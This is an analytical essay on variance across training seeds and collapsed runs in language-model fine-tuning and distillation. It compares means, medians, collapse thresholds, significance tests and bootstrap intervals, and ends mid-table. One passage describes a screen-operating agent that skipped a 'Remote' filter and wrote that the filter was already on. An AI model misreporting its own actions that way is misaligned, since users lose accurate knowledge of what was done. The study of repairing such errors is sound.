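The student reads a request and picks the function that fulfils it from two to four candidates from healthcare, insurance and fitness software. It is a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 515 examples. The 20-billion-parameter teacher scored every candidate once, in advance, and agreed with the correct answer on 83.1% of the training examples. The seed sets the data order and the initial values of an adapter and a small candidate-ranking layer, both added to the model.

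The test has only 111 requests, so each answer is worth 0.9 points. All eight methods train on the correct answers, and seven add something to that.

| Method | Addition to the baseline | Accuracy of each run (%) | Mean ± SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 87.4, 85.6, 75.7, 85.6, 83.8, 77.5 | 82.6 ± 4.8 |
| Delayed | Teacher's scores, phased in from the fifth pass | 85.6, 81.1, 83.8, 79.3 | 82.5 ± 2.8 |
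| Order-only | Only the teacher's ranking of the candidates | 83.8, 77.5, 77.5, 84.7 | 80.9 ± 3.9 |
| Combined | Teacher's scores and the paraphrase term | 85.6, 75.7, 70.3, 81.1 | 78.2 ± 6.6 |
| Paraphrase | A term that makes the model represent rewordings alike | 77.5, 80.2, 52.3, 85.6, 82.9 | 75.7 ± 13.4 |
| Confidence-weighted | Teacher's scores, weighted by its confidence | 74.8, 64.9, 67.6, 88.3 | 73.9 ± 10.5 |
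| Plain distillation | Teacher's scores on every example | 81.1, 82.0, 48.7, 31.5, 62.2 | 61.1 ± 22.1 |
| Agreement-only | Teacher's scores only where its top choice is correct | 86.5, 83.8, 0.9 | 57.1 ± 48.7 |

The "±" is a sample SD, although the five plain distillation scores give 21.6, not the reported 22.1. Comparing a single run of each method could have been badly misleading. Under seed 123, plain distillation beat the baseline by 6.3 points, but its mean is 21.5 points lower than the baseline's.

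### Four summaries of the same runs

For the agreement-only method, the range within one SD of the mean is 8.4% to 105.8%. It includes scores above 100%, which are impossible, and excludes the collapsed run, which scored 0.9%. A 95% confidence interval for the mean would extend from −64% to 178%.

The next table summarizes each method in four ways, with its rank in brackets for the first three. A run counts as collapsed if it scores below 55%, the threshold that Sumit and colleagues chose. "Survivors" are the other runs.

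| Method | Mean | Median | Survivors' mean | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.6 (1) | 84.7 (1) | 82.6 (2) | 0 of 6 |
| Delayed | 82.5 (2) | 82.4 (3) | 82.5 (3) | 0 of 4 |
| Order-only | 80.9 (3) | 80.6 (4) | 80.9 (5) | 0 of 4 |
| Combined | 78.2 (4) | 78.4 (6) | 78.2 (6) | 0 of 4 |
| Paraphrase | 75.7 (5) | 80.2 (5) | 81.5 (4) | 1 of 5 |
| Confidence-weighted | 73.9 (6) | 71.2 (7) | 73.9 (8) | 0 of 4 |
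| Plain distillation | 61.1 (7) | 62.2 (8) | 75.1 (7) | 2 of 5 |
| Agreement-only | 57.1 (8) | 83.8 (2) | 85.1 (1) | 1 of 3 |

The agreement-only method ranks last by mean, second by median, and first by the mean of the runs that did not collapse. Only plain distillation collapsed more often. All three rankings are valid because each summary measures something different.

The mean estimates the score to expect from training once and keeping the model even if the run collapsed. The median describes a middle-scoring run, however badly the worst one failed. The mean of the runs that didn't collapse is useful to a developer who tests each model and retrains after a collapse. That developer also needs the collapse rate to estimate how many runs this will take. If one run in three collapses, it takes 1.5 runs on average to get one that works.

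The mean follows from the last two numbers. For the agreement-only method, two-thirds of 85.1 plus one-third of 0.9 is 57.1. Very different methods can have the same mean, so the two parts are more useful when reported separately. In *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022) reported them separately for fine-tuning an older language model. They averaged five successful runs per method, plotted the share of runs that succeeded, and also reported how the methods compared when failed runs were included.

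Averaging only the runs that did not collapse favors methods that collapse, because only those methods have their worst runs excluded. The agreement-only method's mean of 85.1 is 2.5 points above the baseline's, but it leaves out a third of the runs. If the baseline's worst third, the runs at 75.7 and 77.5, were also left out, its mean would be 85.6, slightly above the agreement-only method's.

Plain distillation's five scores look more like a wide spread than two clusters, and their mean and median almost agree. Sumit and colleagues describe the results as bimodal, with the three runs that did not collapse near or slightly below the baseline, but one of those three scored 62.2, 20 points below the baseline's mean.

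Choosing the mean or the median can reverse the sign of an effect. In single runs, adding descriptions of the functions to the prompt appeared to raise the baseline's accuracy by 3.8 points, but the two runs used different test questions. Sumit and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same questions with three seeds each. The runs with descriptions scored 86.5, 67.6 and 86.5, and those without scored 85.6, 75.7 and 87.4. Descriptions lowered the mean by 2.7 points but raised the median by 0.9. Sumit and colleagues conclude that the data don't support an effect in either direction. The difference in means has a standard error of 7.3 points, so the data don't rule out an effect either.

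### Wrong functions and missing answers

Sumit and colleagues read the outputs of the most extreme collapsed models and found two kinds of failure. In the worst plain distillation run, the student still produced reasoning and named a function, but it confused related functions. For example, when asked to return equipment, it chose the function that lists equipment. Its accuracy was 31.5%, about the same as random guessing.

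The collapsed agreement-only run scored far below guessing because the scoring program found no answer in 107 of its 111 outputs. The model wrote a well-formed chain of reasoning, then produced a single Chinese character meaning "cut" and stopped before naming a function. The run still scored a perfect 1.0 for consistency between rewordings of the same request, because it failed on all of them alike.

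That model is useless to a user, so the run should count as a collapse in any estimate of how often training produces a working model. But only four outputs contained an answer, one of them correct, which is too few to judge whether the student learned which function to choose. The paper also defines accuracy by the ranking layer's top choice, and that layer scores every candidate regardless of what the model writes, so the missing answers must come from scoring the text. The ranking layer might have chosen well in this run, but Sumit and colleagues don't report its choices separately.

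Reporting the share of outputs with a valid answer, and the accuracy among those, would make this kind of failure visible. The distinction matters because a format failure may be easier to repair than a loss of knowledge. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, one model based on Gpt-OSS left out the requested answer line in 70% of its Greek responses, although it reasoned in Greek. A repair aimed at the format cut that to 26%.

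### Failed runs in BERT fine-tuning

Researchers met the same problem when fine-tuning BERT, a 2018 language model, for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (2018) plotted 20 runs per task and described some as "degenerate", with scores close to random guessing. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues trained BERT 625 times on each of three small datasets, combining 25 initializations of its new output layer with 25 data orders. On two of the datasets the scores formed two clear peaks, one near the score for always giving the most common answer. The standard deviation was 6 to 10 points on the small datasets but 0.3 on a dataset of 67,000 examples.

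A small SD can also come from consistent failure. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, compared training recipes over 25 seeds. On one task, where always giving the more common answer scores 53%, the standard recipe averaged 50.9% with an SD of 4.5 points. Most of its runs had probably failed. Another recipe, Mixout, averaged 65.3% with an SD of 7.9, so the standard recipe would rank as more stable by SD.

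Mosbach and colleagues traced the failures to updates that almost vanished in the model's lower layers early in training. One cause was that the usual BERT code omitted a correction that makes the first steps smaller, as *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) also found with 50 seeds. Restoring the correction and training for longer raised the average to 67.3% and cut the SD to 2.7.

Short training was another cause. When Mosbach and colleagues reduced three datasets to 1,000 examples, many more runs failed, but almost all the failures disappeared when they trained for as many steps as they had on the full data. The distillation students received at most about 320 updates each, so training them for longer would be an obvious experiment.

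Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, argue that the SD is too narrow a measure of instability. If one model answers only the first half of a test correctly and another only the second half, both score 50% and the SD is zero, yet they disagree on every question. In one of their BERT experiments, Mixout had the lowest SD of five recipes, but its models disagreed on 8.8% of examples, the second-highest rate. Du and Nguyen found that different measures of instability agree better when training is less stable. The SD will therefore usually rise when a run collapses, but it can't show whether one run failed badly or several varied.

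### Where to draw the line

Mosbach and colleagues count a run as failed if it does no better than always giving the most common answer, a threshold suggested by the low peak in Dodge and colleagues' results. That score depends only on the test data, so researchers can fix the threshold before training. Razdaibiedina and colleagues applied a similar threshold to scores on training examples they had held out when deciding which runs to leave out of their averages, so the test scores didn't determine which runs were included.

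Sumit and colleagues give no reason for choosing 55%. Guessing would score roughly a third on their task, and the number of collapses depends on where the line falls between that level and normal performance:

| Threshold | Paraphrase | Confidence-weighted | Plain distillation | Agreement-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (roughly guessing) | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| 50% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
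| 55% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| 65% | 1 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 3 |

The main finding, that three methods collapse, depends on the 55% accuracy cutoff. With a cutoff of 50%, two methods collapse, and with 65%, four do. The paraphrase method's only collapsed run scored 52.3% and would have passed the 55% cutoff with four more correct answers.

Raising the collapse threshold from 55% to 65% increases plain distillation's collapse rate from 40% to 60%, but it also raises the survivors' mean from 75.1 to 81.5, because the run at 62.2 no longer counts as a survivor. A researcher could therefore make the same five runs look more reliable by lowering the threshold, or more accurate by raising it.

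Researchers who choose the threshold after seeing the results can easily favour one method, even unintentionally. Someone who preferred the confidence-weighted method could use the 55% threshold to report that it had no collapses while the paraphrase method had one, even though the confidence-weighted method has the lower mean and median. Nothing suggests that Sumit and colleagues chose 55% for this reason, and any threshold between 52.4% and 62.1% would have given the same counts. They published every score, so readers can apply their own threshold.

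### What small counts can show

With so few runs, even a large difference in collapse counts is weak evidence. Fisher's exact test, the usual test for such counts, works by listing every arrangement with the same totals, as the BMJ, a medical journal, explains. If all three runs of one method collapse and none of the other's three do, there are 20 possible arrangements, as in the rank test on six runs, and two of them put all three collapses under the same method. The p-value for even this most extreme result is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1, so no comparison of three runs with three can reach the 5% threshold. With five runs per method, reaching the threshold takes four collapses against none, and with ten it takes five.

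Fisher's test is somewhat too strict here because it treats the total number of collapses as fixed in advance. Barnard's test drops this assumption and uses the shared collapse rate that makes the result most likely, which is 50% in this case. At that rate, a three-to-nothing split in either direction has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03, so the result would be significant. Two collapses against none would still not be significant (p = 0.22).

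An exact confidence interval shows how uncertain a collapse rate estimated from a single count is. According to NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a guide from the US standards agency, approximate intervals can be inaccurate for small samples, and the most common formula can give a lower limit below zero. For one collapse in three runs, that formula gives −20% to 87%. For none in three, it gives exactly 0% to 0%, even though three good runs don't prove that a method never collapses. The upper limit in the exact method is the highest rate that would still produce as few collapses as observed, or fewer, 2.5% of the time. With no collapses in three runs, solving (1 − p)³ = 0.025 gives an upper limit of p = 0.71. When there is at least one collapse, the lower limit is the lowest rate that would produce as many collapses as observed, or more, 2.5% of the time.

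| Collapses | Exact 95% interval for the collapse rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |
| 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% |
| 0 of 6 | 0% to 46% |

The last two rows are plain distillation and the baseline. Their intervals overlap widely, and Fisher's test gives p = 0.18. Welch's test on the accuracies gives a lower value, p = 0.09, partly because Fisher's test uses only the number of collapsed runs, not how far each run's accuracy fell. There is also little evidence that distillation methods as a group collapse more often than the baseline. If the four collapses were distributed at random among the 35 runs, there would be a 45% chance that none of the six baseline runs collapsed.

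These counts also limit what the study can show about why runs collapse. Sumit and colleagues suggest that collapse happens when training uses the teacher's scores at full strength from the start, while the ranking layer is still random. They point out that the delayed and order-only methods, which avoid this, never collapsed. But those two methods had eight runs in total, and comparing them with the 13 runs of the three methods that did collapse gives p = 0.13. They acknowledge that the combined method also used the scores at full strength from the start and had no collapses in four runs. The paraphrase method doesn't add the teacher's scores to its loss at all, so its collapse needs another explanation.

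Sumit and colleagues didn't fix the number of runs in advance. They added seeds over four days according to how informative they expected each run to be, and they gave the agreement-only method fewer because its collapse seemed decisive. They reported every run, but stopping after a striking result can still bias the measured collapse rate. If researchers always stopped at the first collapse, a method that truly collapses in 20% of runs would appear to collapse in about 40% on average.

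Telling a collapse rate of 20% from one of 5% takes far more runs than any of these methods had. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% threshold, the standard formula is

n ≈ [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average, here 12.5%. This gives (0.917 + 0.383)² ÷ 0.15² = 75 runs per arm, and a correction that approximates Fisher's stricter test raises it to about 88. Medical researchers face the same numbers. *Double-chamber syringe versus classic syringes for peripheral intravenous drug administration*, a trial protocol, plans for 73 patients per group to distinguish complication rates of 19% and 5%, and that is with a less demanding one-sided test. At 35 to 50 minutes per run, 150 distillation runs would take 88 to 125 hours on one graphics card, compared with about 30 hours for the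 entire study.

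## Ten and thirty-two runs that showed outcomes three would miss

Few researchers can do 75 runs per arm, but in two studies from 2026, researchers repeated one configuration often enough to show what a three-run table can leave out. The first study's ten runs included occasional failures, and the second's 32 runs included occasional large gains. Neither study used preference learning, so these rates don't carry over to DPO or RLHF, but the scores show how common summary statistics behave when a few runs end far from the rest.

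### A repair that worked in some runs

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, studied a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates a computer from screenshots. On a copy of the job site Indeed, the agent was supposed to search for remote jobs, but it never clicked the "Remote" filter and wrote that the filter was already on. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each step and supplied the right action. Sahu and Pandey then trained the agent with both GRPO, using those judgements as the reward, and direct imitation of the corrected actions. Unlike preference learning, this method uses no pairs of responses and no reward model fitted to such pairs.

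The score is the share of 21 new screenshots on which the agent takes the corrective action. The original agent scored 0.05. Five training runs scored 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76.

In an earlier draft, Sahu and Pandey reported no successes in 14 tests and concluded that training couldn't fix this error. They retracted the claim after the five runs and now describe the 0 out of 14 as one draw from a highly variable process. Fourteen failures are fairly good evidence about a single trained model, since they put its success rate below 23% with 95% confidence. But they all come from one training run, and another run of the same method reached 0.86.

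### Two clusters or one wide spread

When Sahu and Pandey increased the number of runs to ten, the scores seemed to form two clusters, with about 40% near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. They checked this with Hartigan's dip test, which compares the curve showing the share of runs at or below each score with the closest curve that a single-peaked distribution could produce. The "dip" is the largest gap between the two curves, and the p-value is the chance of a dip at least that large if the distribution has only one peak.

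In the test for whether the scores have a single peak, p was 0.07 with ten runs and 0.38 with five. Sahu and Pandey write that the ten-run test rejects a single peak, but 0.07 doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold, so the result is only suggestive. They also found that two bell curves fitted the ten scores much better than one, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a bell curve can fit three or four scores very tightly if they happen to be close.

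The test can be decisive with more runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) applied it to 80 runs of a small language model and got p < 0.001.

Some runs clearly failed, whether or not the scores form two clusters. Three of the ten scored below 0.10, which gives a 95% interval of 7% to 65% for the failure rate. In another check, 7 of 23 trained models failed badly, which gives an interval of 13% to 53% if they all had the same chance of failing. At a failure rate of 30%, a set of three runs would include no failures about a third of the time.

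The failures don't seem to come from a limit on what the agent can represent. Changing the adapter's size or the amount of training data made no consistent difference. Training the same configuration twice gave 0.05 the first time and 0.86 the second. A different agent, Fara-7B, learned the same click with no collapses.

### An interval calculated from screenshots

For the five runs, Sahu and Pandey report a mean of 0.53 with a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.63. That is surprisingly narrow for scores between 0.00 and 0.86. They obtained it by pooling the 21 screenshots from each of the five models into 105 results and resampling those. The ordinary formula for 105 independent successes and failures gives the same answer:

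0.533 ± 1.96 × √(0.533 × 0.467 ÷ 105) = 0.44 to 0.63

The results aren't independent, though, because all 21 from one run depend on whether that run worked. There are only five independent observations of training, with a sample SD of 0.39 and a standard error of 0.39 ÷ √5 = 0.17. The multiplier for five runs is 2.776, so the interval is 0.53 ± 0.48, or 0.05 to 1.02. This covers nearly the whole scale and is five times as wide as the published interval.

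Testing each model on more screenshots would narrow the pooled interval but give no more information about the next training run. The p-value that Gauthier and colleagues calculated from 817 prompts has the same limitation.

The wider interval leaves the average success rate almost unknown, and its lower end is barely above the original agent's 0.05. But a single run at 0.86 is enough to show that training can teach the click.

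### Where the variation came from

Sahu and Pandey also measured which parts of the procedure caused the spread. They collected three separate batches of training data and trained on each with the same eight seeds, making 24 runs. If one batch gives high scores under all eight seeds, the calculation attributes that variation to the data. If one seed gives high scores on all three batches, it attributes the variation to the seed. Whatever neither explains is the residual. The variances of the components add up, so each has a share of the total:

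| Source | SD | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of training data | 0.26 | 0.068 | 48% |
| Residual | 0.22 | 0.048 | 34% |
| Training seed | 0.12 | 0.014 | 10% |
| Choice of test screenshots | 0.10 | 0.010 | 7% |
| Repeating the test on the same model | about 0 | about 0 | about 0% |

They conclude that reseeding is never the main source of variation, but the 10% covers only seeds that are good or bad on every batch. If seed 3 works well on one batch and badly on another, the difference goes into the residual, along with any variation between exact repeats of a run. With one run for each combination of batch and seed, they can't separate the two.

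The SD in a three-seed table made from one batch would include the seed and residual components, giving about √(0.12² + 0.22²) = 0.25. Collecting new data for every run would add the variation between batches and raise the SD to 0.36. In many preference-learning papers, every run is trained on the same public dataset, so the SDs also leave out how much the result would change with another sample of preference pairs.

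The 48% is uncertain because it rests on three batches. The Greek runs showed that an SD from three values could be off by a factor of two in one direction and six in the other. On two easier repairs, the data's share was only about 16% to 22%.

Results also depend on how researchers create each new batch. When Sahu and Pandey drew subsets from one large batch instead of collecting separate ones, the SD fell from 0.36 to 0.18, and none of the 24 runs failed, compared with three of ten. Subsets of one batch share many examples, so they are much more alike than separately collected batches.

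With this much variation, comparing two methods takes many runs. Sahu and Pandey estimate that it would take about 46 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between this repair and a similar one, which averaged 0.71. They used population SDs, and sample SDs raise the estimate to 58. They also considered a true gain of 7.7 points, a size reported in papers on such agents. In a comparison of single runs with an SD of about 0.3, that gain would look like a loss 33% to 44% of the time. With three runs per condition and normally distributed scores, it would still look like a loss 38% of the time.

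### The interquartile mean and the bootstrap

Since the mean and SD describe two clusters poorly, Sahu and Pandey also report an interquartile mean (IQM) with a stratified bootstrap interval. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended both for comparing algorithms across many tasks with only a few runs on each. The IQM drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. With three runs on each of 26 games, for example, it drops 19 of the 78 scores at each end and averages the remaining 40. This means a single game with extreme scores has little effect on the IQM, even though it can dominate the mean of all the scores.

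The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing a new sample of the same size from the observed scores, with replacement, so some scores appear more than once and others not at all. It repeats this several thousand times and calculates the summary for each sample. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The stratified bootstrap resamples each task's runs separately, so every task keeps the same number of runs. With only one task, it is the same as the ordinary bootstrap.

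The interquartile mean (IQM) of the five runs is 0.60. This is the average of 0.24, 0.76 and 0.81, the scores left after dropping the lowest (0.00) and the highest (0.86). Only one score is dropped from each end because the trimming function in SciPy, a standard Python library, rounds a quarter of five, 1.25, down to one. The mean of all five runs is 0.53 and the median is 0.76. Resampling the five runs gives a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.82 for the mean, much wider than the interval from screenshots.

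For the ten runs, Sahu and Pandey report an IQM of 0.56 with an interval of 0.19 to 0.81. Four runs scored near 0.09 and six near 0.80. The IQM drops the two lowest and two highest scores and averages the rest, which gives (2 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.80) ÷ 6 = 0.56. Like the mean, it falls between the two clusters, where few runs end up. The interval covers most of the gap between the clusters because some resamples contain mostly failed runs and others almost none.

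Three runs of a single task are too few for either method. A quarter of three is 0.75, which rounds down to zero, so SciPy trims nothing and the IQM equals the mean. Trimming exactly three-quarters of a run at each end would give the middle run four times the weight of each of the other two, and would raise the IQM of the Greek scores from 73.8 to 75.0.

The bootstrap can draw three runs in only 27 ordered ways. In the Greek example, with one collapsed run, the possibilities are:

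| Copies of the collapsed run | Ordered draws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 29.6% |
| 1 | 12 | 44.4% |
| 2 | 6 | 22.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 3.7% |

Almost 30% of the resamples omit the collapsed run. The lowest possible mean comes from drawing the worst run three times, which has a probability of 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end. Drawing the best run three times is equally likely, so the interval for three different scores is always their range, here 68.7 to 76.4. If scores are distributed symmetrically, this nominal 95% interval contains the true average only 75% of the time. The t-based interval for the same runs was 62.9 to 84.7.

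If all three runs succeed, the bootstrap has no failure to draw from, and the interval will look precise however often the method fails.

### What trimming leaves out

Trimming limits the effect of unusual scores on an average, but it can also remove collapsed runs, which users care about. When many runs form two tight clusters, successes and failures, the failures don't affect the IQM until they exceed 25% of runs. A method that collapses one time in five would therefore have the same IQM as one that never does. Above 25%, the IQM falls steeply, and by 75% it reflects only the failures.

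Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make a related objection to the interval around the IQM. The interval measures uncertainty about an average, so it shrinks as runs accumulate, even if individual runs remain just as unpredictable. They trained simulated robots 100 times on each of 59 tasks with two algorithms. For about two-thirds of the task-algorithm combinations, the scores differed significantly from a bell curve. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of PPO runs failed, and neither the IQM's interval nor the mean ± SD extended to the failed runs' scores.

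If a share f of runs fail and their scores cluster tightly at D below the rest, the failures lie (1 − f) × D below the mean, while the SD is D × √(f(1 − f)). When f is less than half, the first quantity is larger, so the mean ± SD range leaves out the failures.

Tanaka and Mahmood suggest plotting every run, highlighting those at the 5th and 95th percentiles, and reporting the range between them. They acknowledge that percentiles are less reliable with few runs and therefore less useful for large language models. With three runs, the range covers almost the whole distance from worst to best, but plotting every run works with any number of runs.

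Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting performance profiles alongside the IQM. A profile shows the share of runs above every possible score, so a cluster of failed runs of any size appears as a step.

### Thirty-two runs with random rewards

Rare outcomes can also be good ones. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO but decided each reward by a coin flip, so the reward contained no information about which answers were correct. Earlier researchers had found that this sometimes improves a model, and they disagree about why. Mao and colleagues suggest that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour the model already has, and that random updates sometimes strengthen it by chance.

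In one condition, they started from a partly trained version of OLMo 2 that solved 20.5% of 200 arithmetic problems. The training prompts kept the instruction to solve a math problem but replaced the problem itself with random tokens. After 500 updates with each of 32 seeds, the results were:

| Summary of the final scores | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 17.5% |
| Sample SD | 16.2 points |
| Median | 13.5% |
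| Interquartile mean | 15.1% |
| Gains of more than ten points | 4 of 32 |
| Final score of 5% or less | 8 of 32 |

All three averages are below the starting score, yet four runs finished at 35.0%, 49.0%, 53.0% and 68.5%. The mean ± SD range is 1.3% to 33.7%, which excludes all four. The IQM drops the eight lowest and eight highest runs, which removes every run that finished at 5% or less and all four large gains.

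If the true rate of large gains is 4 in 32, three runs have a 33% chance of including at least one. The rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.5% to 29.0%, so the chance for three runs could be from 10% to 64%. At the 4-in-32 rate, a 95% chance of seeing at least one large gain would require 23 runs.

The 32 runs contain 4,960 possible sets of three, and 32% of those sets have a mean above the starting score, even though the mean of all 32 runs is below it. Nearly nine in ten of these misleading sets include at least one of the four runs with large gains. If preference learning researchers use random rewards as a control, one lucky run could make the control look as good as a real reward.

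Comparing means would also have hidden the effect of the instruction. Mao and colleagues did another 32 training runs on random tokens without it, and all of them finished between 14.5% and 23.0%. The average change in score didn't differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.33), and neither did the number of large gains, which was four with the instruction and none without (p = 0.125). But 16 of the 32 runs with the instruction moved more than ten points up or down, compared with none of the runs without it (p = 0.00003). They chose this comparison after seeing the results, but it remains significant after correction for all 290 tests they ran. The random text also differed slightly between conditions, so the instruction may not account for the whole effect.

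Many of their charts highlight the best run for each checkpoint. They say this shows what one run attained, not what to expect. The best result also depends on the number of seeds. If each run had a 4 in 32 chance of a large gain, the best of three runs would show one 33% of the time, the best of eight 66% and the best of 32 almost always.

Results also depend on when training stops. In a related condition, one run reached 86.0% at step 300 but finished at 22.5%, while another rose from 18.5% to 86.5% in its last 100 steps. Some of the gains may reflect how the models present their answers, since scores changed considerably with the rule for extracting the final number.

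### When the mean and the typical run move apart

In both studies, a change in how often runs succeed would affect the mean and the most common outcome differently. Suppose successful runs score 80% and failed ones 5%. If the success rate rises from 40% to 60%, the mean rises from 35% to 50%, but the most common outcome rises from 5% to 80%. The median of three runs would be 80% with probability 35% before the change and 65% after it. A table of these medians could therefore show a gain of 75 points, no change, or a loss of 75 points.

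Zhao and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained small models to add long numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. As the models grew, the most common score jumped suddenly at one size, while the mean rose more gradually. They measured the share of runs scoring above 20% separately from the average score of those runs. Both changed mostly smoothly with model size, so much of the apparent jump came from a gradual rise in the chance of success. On a similar counting task, one seed gave a smooth curve across model sizes and another a sudden jump.

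They found the same split in a 500-million-parameter Qwen model after resetting its last attention layer and output layer and training it further on a mixture that was 10% multiple-choice questions. Across 80 seeds, one group scored near zero because the models didn't produce valid answers, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture had no failed cluster. Resetting whole layers adds more randomness than ordinary preference learning does, so typical DPO runs probably fail less often. But the result shows that a larger model or a different data mixture can change the collapse rate.

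## A collapse that every seed reproduced

In most of the cases so far, a configuration collapsed under some seeds and not others. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a collapse that didn't depend on the seed. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three seeds at each of eight learning rates, and at each rate either all three runs collapsed at about the same time or none did. The training used mathematics problems with checkable answers, without preferences or a learned reward model. But the study shows that results from three seeds can agree completely without indicating what would happen at a slightly higher learning rate or in a longer run.

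### Learning from an older copy

In GRPO, the model generates several answers to each problem. Some are much longer than others, so processors sit idle if training waits for the longest. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by having some processors keep generating answers with a copy of the model while others update the model itself. The copy falls further behind with each update, so the model learns from answers generated by an older version of itself.

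Staleness is the age of that copy, counted in updates. Song and colleagues refreshed the copy every S updates, so S sets how stale it can get. They tried S = 8, 16 and 32 at four constant learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. Each update used eight answers to each of 256 problems, with each answer scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

They define collapse as an abrupt, severe drop in the average reward of the answers written during training, with accuracy on test problems as supporting evidence. They call a run stable if they saw no collapse before it ended. They give no numerical threshold, which could affect when a collapse is said to begin. At one learning rate, the reward fell partway in one batch and collapsed in the next, so a stricter reader might date the collapse one batch earlier.

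The table shows how many updates each configuration completed before it collapsed. The 1B and 3B Llama models gave identical results.

| Copy refreshed every | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 updates | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on S multiplied by the learning rate. Runs stayed stable when the product was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more, so doubling the staleness roughly halves the highest safe learning rate. When a run collapsed depended only on the learning rate:

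updates before collapse = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ learning rate

An unstable run collapses once the learning rates of all its updates add up to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, tested only at S = 16, collapsed at twice that total.

The fit is less exact than it looks. Song and colleagues date a collapse by the copy that generated the first bad answers, which rounds each collapse time up to the next refresh. They calculate that any true total between 2.88 and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ would have produced the same table.

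### Three seeds, one outcome

The main experiment used one seed per configuration. Song and colleagues then repeated the 3B runs at S = 32 with three seeds. At the four learning rates in the table, all three seeds collapsed in the same batch.

Each batch here covers 32 updates, so the agreement is uninformative at the highest rate, where any collapse in the first 32 updates falls in the same batch. It is more informative at 10⁻⁷, where all three runs collapsed in the tenth batch. If each run had collapsed at random in one of the first ten batches, the chance of all three coinciding would have been 1 in 100. The same reasoning gives 1 in 25 at 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 in 4 at 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 10,000 for all three rates together.

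The runs would also agree perfectly if the seed had failed to take effect, as in Li's DPO runs. That seems unlikely here, because Song and colleagues describe the reward curves as nearly identical, not identical.

They also ran three seeds at each of four lower learning rates, from 8 × 10⁻⁸ down to 5 × 10⁻⁸. All twelve runs were stable for 500 updates. Lowering the rate by a fifth, from 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁸, therefore changed the result from three collapses to none.

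### Why noise hardly moves the collapse time

Song and colleagues explain the agreement with a model of how the weights drift. Stale answers bias each update, and the bias can push the weights further in the direction they are already moving. If the staleness and the learning rate are high enough, this feedback keeps the drift going. The AdamW optimizer rescales each update, so the speed of the drift depends mainly on the learning rate and hardly on the strength of the feedback. The run collapses after the weights drift a certain distance, beyond which the stale answers no longer guide training reliably. Halving the learning rate therefore halves the speed of the drift and doubles the time to collapse.

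The seed changes the order of the problems and the sampled answers, which adds random steps to the drift. After t updates, the drift covers a distance proportional to t. The random steps partly cancel out, so their total grows only as √t, and their effect relative to the drift shrinks as 1/√t. Below the boundary there is no sustained drift, and random steps alone would take far longer to cover the same distance.

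This explanation fits the results, but it rests on assumptions that Song and colleagues haven't tested directly. For example, it requires that stale answers don't oppose the drift and that the drift keeps its direction each time the copy is refreshed. The researchers list measurements that would test these assumptions and say the collapse times alone can't confirm the mechanism.

### Three clean runs that end too soon

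A standard deviation over seeds describes the variation at one setting. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, three seeds would give a high mean and a small SD, and a reader who planned to use 10⁻⁷ could not foresee the collapse from either number.

A significance test doesn't help either. When one of three baseline runs collapses, the t-value is 1, but it can be much larger when all three collapse. If the baseline scores 4%, 5% and 6% and a new method scores 49%, 50% and 51%, t is 55. The difference is real at that learning rate, and more seeds would confirm it, yet the two methods might be equally good at a lower rate.

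The length of the run matters just as much. At S = 32 and a rate of 10⁻⁷, researchers who stopped after 250 updates would have had three healthy runs. Halving the rate from 2 × 10⁻⁷ had only postponed the collapse from update 160 to update 320. For the lower rates, the formula gives the time by which an unstable run would have collapsed:

| Learning rate | Collapse time if unstable | Length of the three-seed runs | Length of a further single run |
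|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 400 | 500 | about 1,400 |
| 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 457 | 500 | about 1,400 |
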